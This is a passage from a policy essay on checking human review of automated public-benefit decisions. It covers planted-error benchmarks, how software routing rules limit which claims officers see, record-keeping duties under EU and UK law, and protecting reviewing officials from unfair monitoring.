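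The comparison can also mislead. Officers who have used Insight for years may look only for the kinds of error it flags, even when it is off, so Engstrom and Ho want people with long experience of the work before the tool arrived to take part. Staff who fear for their jobs may try unusually hard on the reserved cases, while those who like the tool may decide as they expect it would. Engstrom and Ho suggest that using teams would make it harder to skew the result deliberately.

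They also doubt that agencies will do this voluntarily, because agencies have more reason to advertise successes than to look for failures. Congress or the president could require it. Courts could also treat a decision as unlawful if the agency had never benchmarked the system behind it, though a claimant would first have to get the case heard. They leave open how many cases to reserve, how often to repeat the benchmarking and who may withdraw a failing tool.

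They warn about agencies that assess their own work, citing Sunnyvale, a Californian city that the Clinton administration praised as a model of performance measurement. When its performance index fell, the city changed the weights, and when that did not help, it dropped the overall measure.

### Which cases reach a reviewer

Every calculation above assumes that an officer sees all 10,000 recommendations. An office could send officers only those the software marks as uncertain. Suppose it sends them 2,000, which include 150 of the 500 errors, and they catch 120. The office can truthfully report that its officers catch 80% of the errors they see, but they catch only 24% of all the errors, because 350 never reached them. A regulator should therefore plant errors before the software sorts the cases, and count the ones that no officer receives.

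Small technical choices can greatly affect how many cases reach a human reviewer. For *Beyond accuracy*, Louise Yorke had eight set-ups of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 parliamentary questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics. She then flagged answers for human review if they scored below 0.99. The set-ups were almost equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3%, but the same rule flagged from 0.9% to 41.0% of their answers. In an office that handles 120 claims a day, those rates would send a reviewer between about one and 49 claims daily.

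For the standard set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of answers, including many of the wrong ones, and the unflagged answers were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% overall. For the set-up where it flagged 0.9%, accuracy hardly changed. That model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and Yorke cautions that the score may have come from a point before the final answer. Sending officers only the cases on which several set-ups disagree would not solve the problem either, because on 191 questions all eight set-ups agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' label.

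Yorke also analysed 37 British and EU policy documents and found that they do not consistently specify how organisations should report such effects. The authority can therefore choose the rule that determines which claims its officers see, and an outsider who asks only about the officers may never learn of that rule.

An authority may send fewer cases to people for reasons other than evasion. Ghanem expects careful audits of a sample to catch more errors than approval of every item when volumes are high, though he presents this as an untested hypothesis. An authority that followed his advice might well make fewer mistakes, but under the ICO's draft guidance, decisions on the claims nobody checked would be solely automated.

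### Who has to keep the records

A court considering the woman's refusal would want to know what the software recommended, what the officer saw and opened, and what they decided and why. A regulator would also need figures for the whole office. Current law guarantees only some of this information.

| Record | What an outsider could check with it | Who must keep it now |
|---|---|---|
| The system's log | What the software did, and when | Authorities using high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, for at least six months, once their duties begin |
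| The officer's first decision and the documents opened | Whether the officer formed a view of the claim | No specific duty in the AI Act's oversight articles or the UK's Articles 22A to 22D |
| Overrides, reasons and considerations | Why the officer disagreed or agreed | The ICO expects organisations to log them, but as guidance |
| The routing rule and the number of cases it sends to officers | Which claims nobody saw | Largely left to the organisation |
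| Results of planted errors | How many errors officers catch | The EDPS recommends documenting them, in a voluntary checklist for EU institutions |

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short. The Dutch fine on Uber in 2026 concerned events from 2018 to 2022, and an authority that kept its logs for only six months would have little left to show an investigator years later. The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels in their instructions. Once that duty applies, a regulator could compare the declared error rate with the override rate, as in the 20% calculation above, provided the software performs as well in use as it did in the supplier's tests.

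The UK has no AI Act, but LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) says that automated decisions must comply with data protection, equality and administrative law, and that the government has added guidance for public bodies. *Beyond accuracy* says that an authority's public transparency record names an accountable role, not a person, and can leave out the model's specification for some off-the-shelf products.

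Claimants who sue for damages in the EU will get little help from new rules of evidence. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have adapted civil procedure to the difficulty of proving what an AI system did, but the Commission withdrew it in February 2025, and Bauer sees no replacement.

A law meant to allow outside scrutiny could require the authority to keep the five records in the table until the time for complaints and legal challenges has passed. The supplier would have to hand over any data that only it can log. Most of these records take little space to store. For example, each document an officer opens adds one line to the log, although that line is evidence only that the officer opened it.

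### Officials under observation

The same records would let a manager follow an officer's day almost minute by minute. The Dutch authority's warning that monitoring can backfire applies here. Recording every change discouraged the Polish job advisers from making corrections. Officers may also resent planted errors as traps, and fear that a first decision they later changed will be used against them.

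Some of this fear is justified, because small tests don't reliably measure an individual officer's performance. If each officer receives five planted errors, an officer who catches half of all errors will miss all five about 3% of the time. In a national authority with 1,000 such officers, about 31 would appear not to have reviewed the files at all.

The EDPS recommends that failures lead to a review of the system, "not scapegoating", and that operators be able to halt the system without reprisal. An authority could go further by reporting test results only for teams and banning their use in appraisals. According to PPC Land, respondents to the Dutch consultation saw a role for data protection officers in overseeing human intervention from inside the organisation. These officers might hold the individual results and give managers only the totals.

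Complete anonymity for reviewers would go too far. In its toolkit, the ICO asks for a way to re-examine decisions if there is "one rogue human reviewer", and nobody could find that reviewer's cases without a name or staff number. The woman's case also depends on a record of who refused her claim and what that officer opened. The regulator's figures don't require names, so the authority can keep case records separate from test results, with the case records available to a court and the test results closed to the officer's manager.
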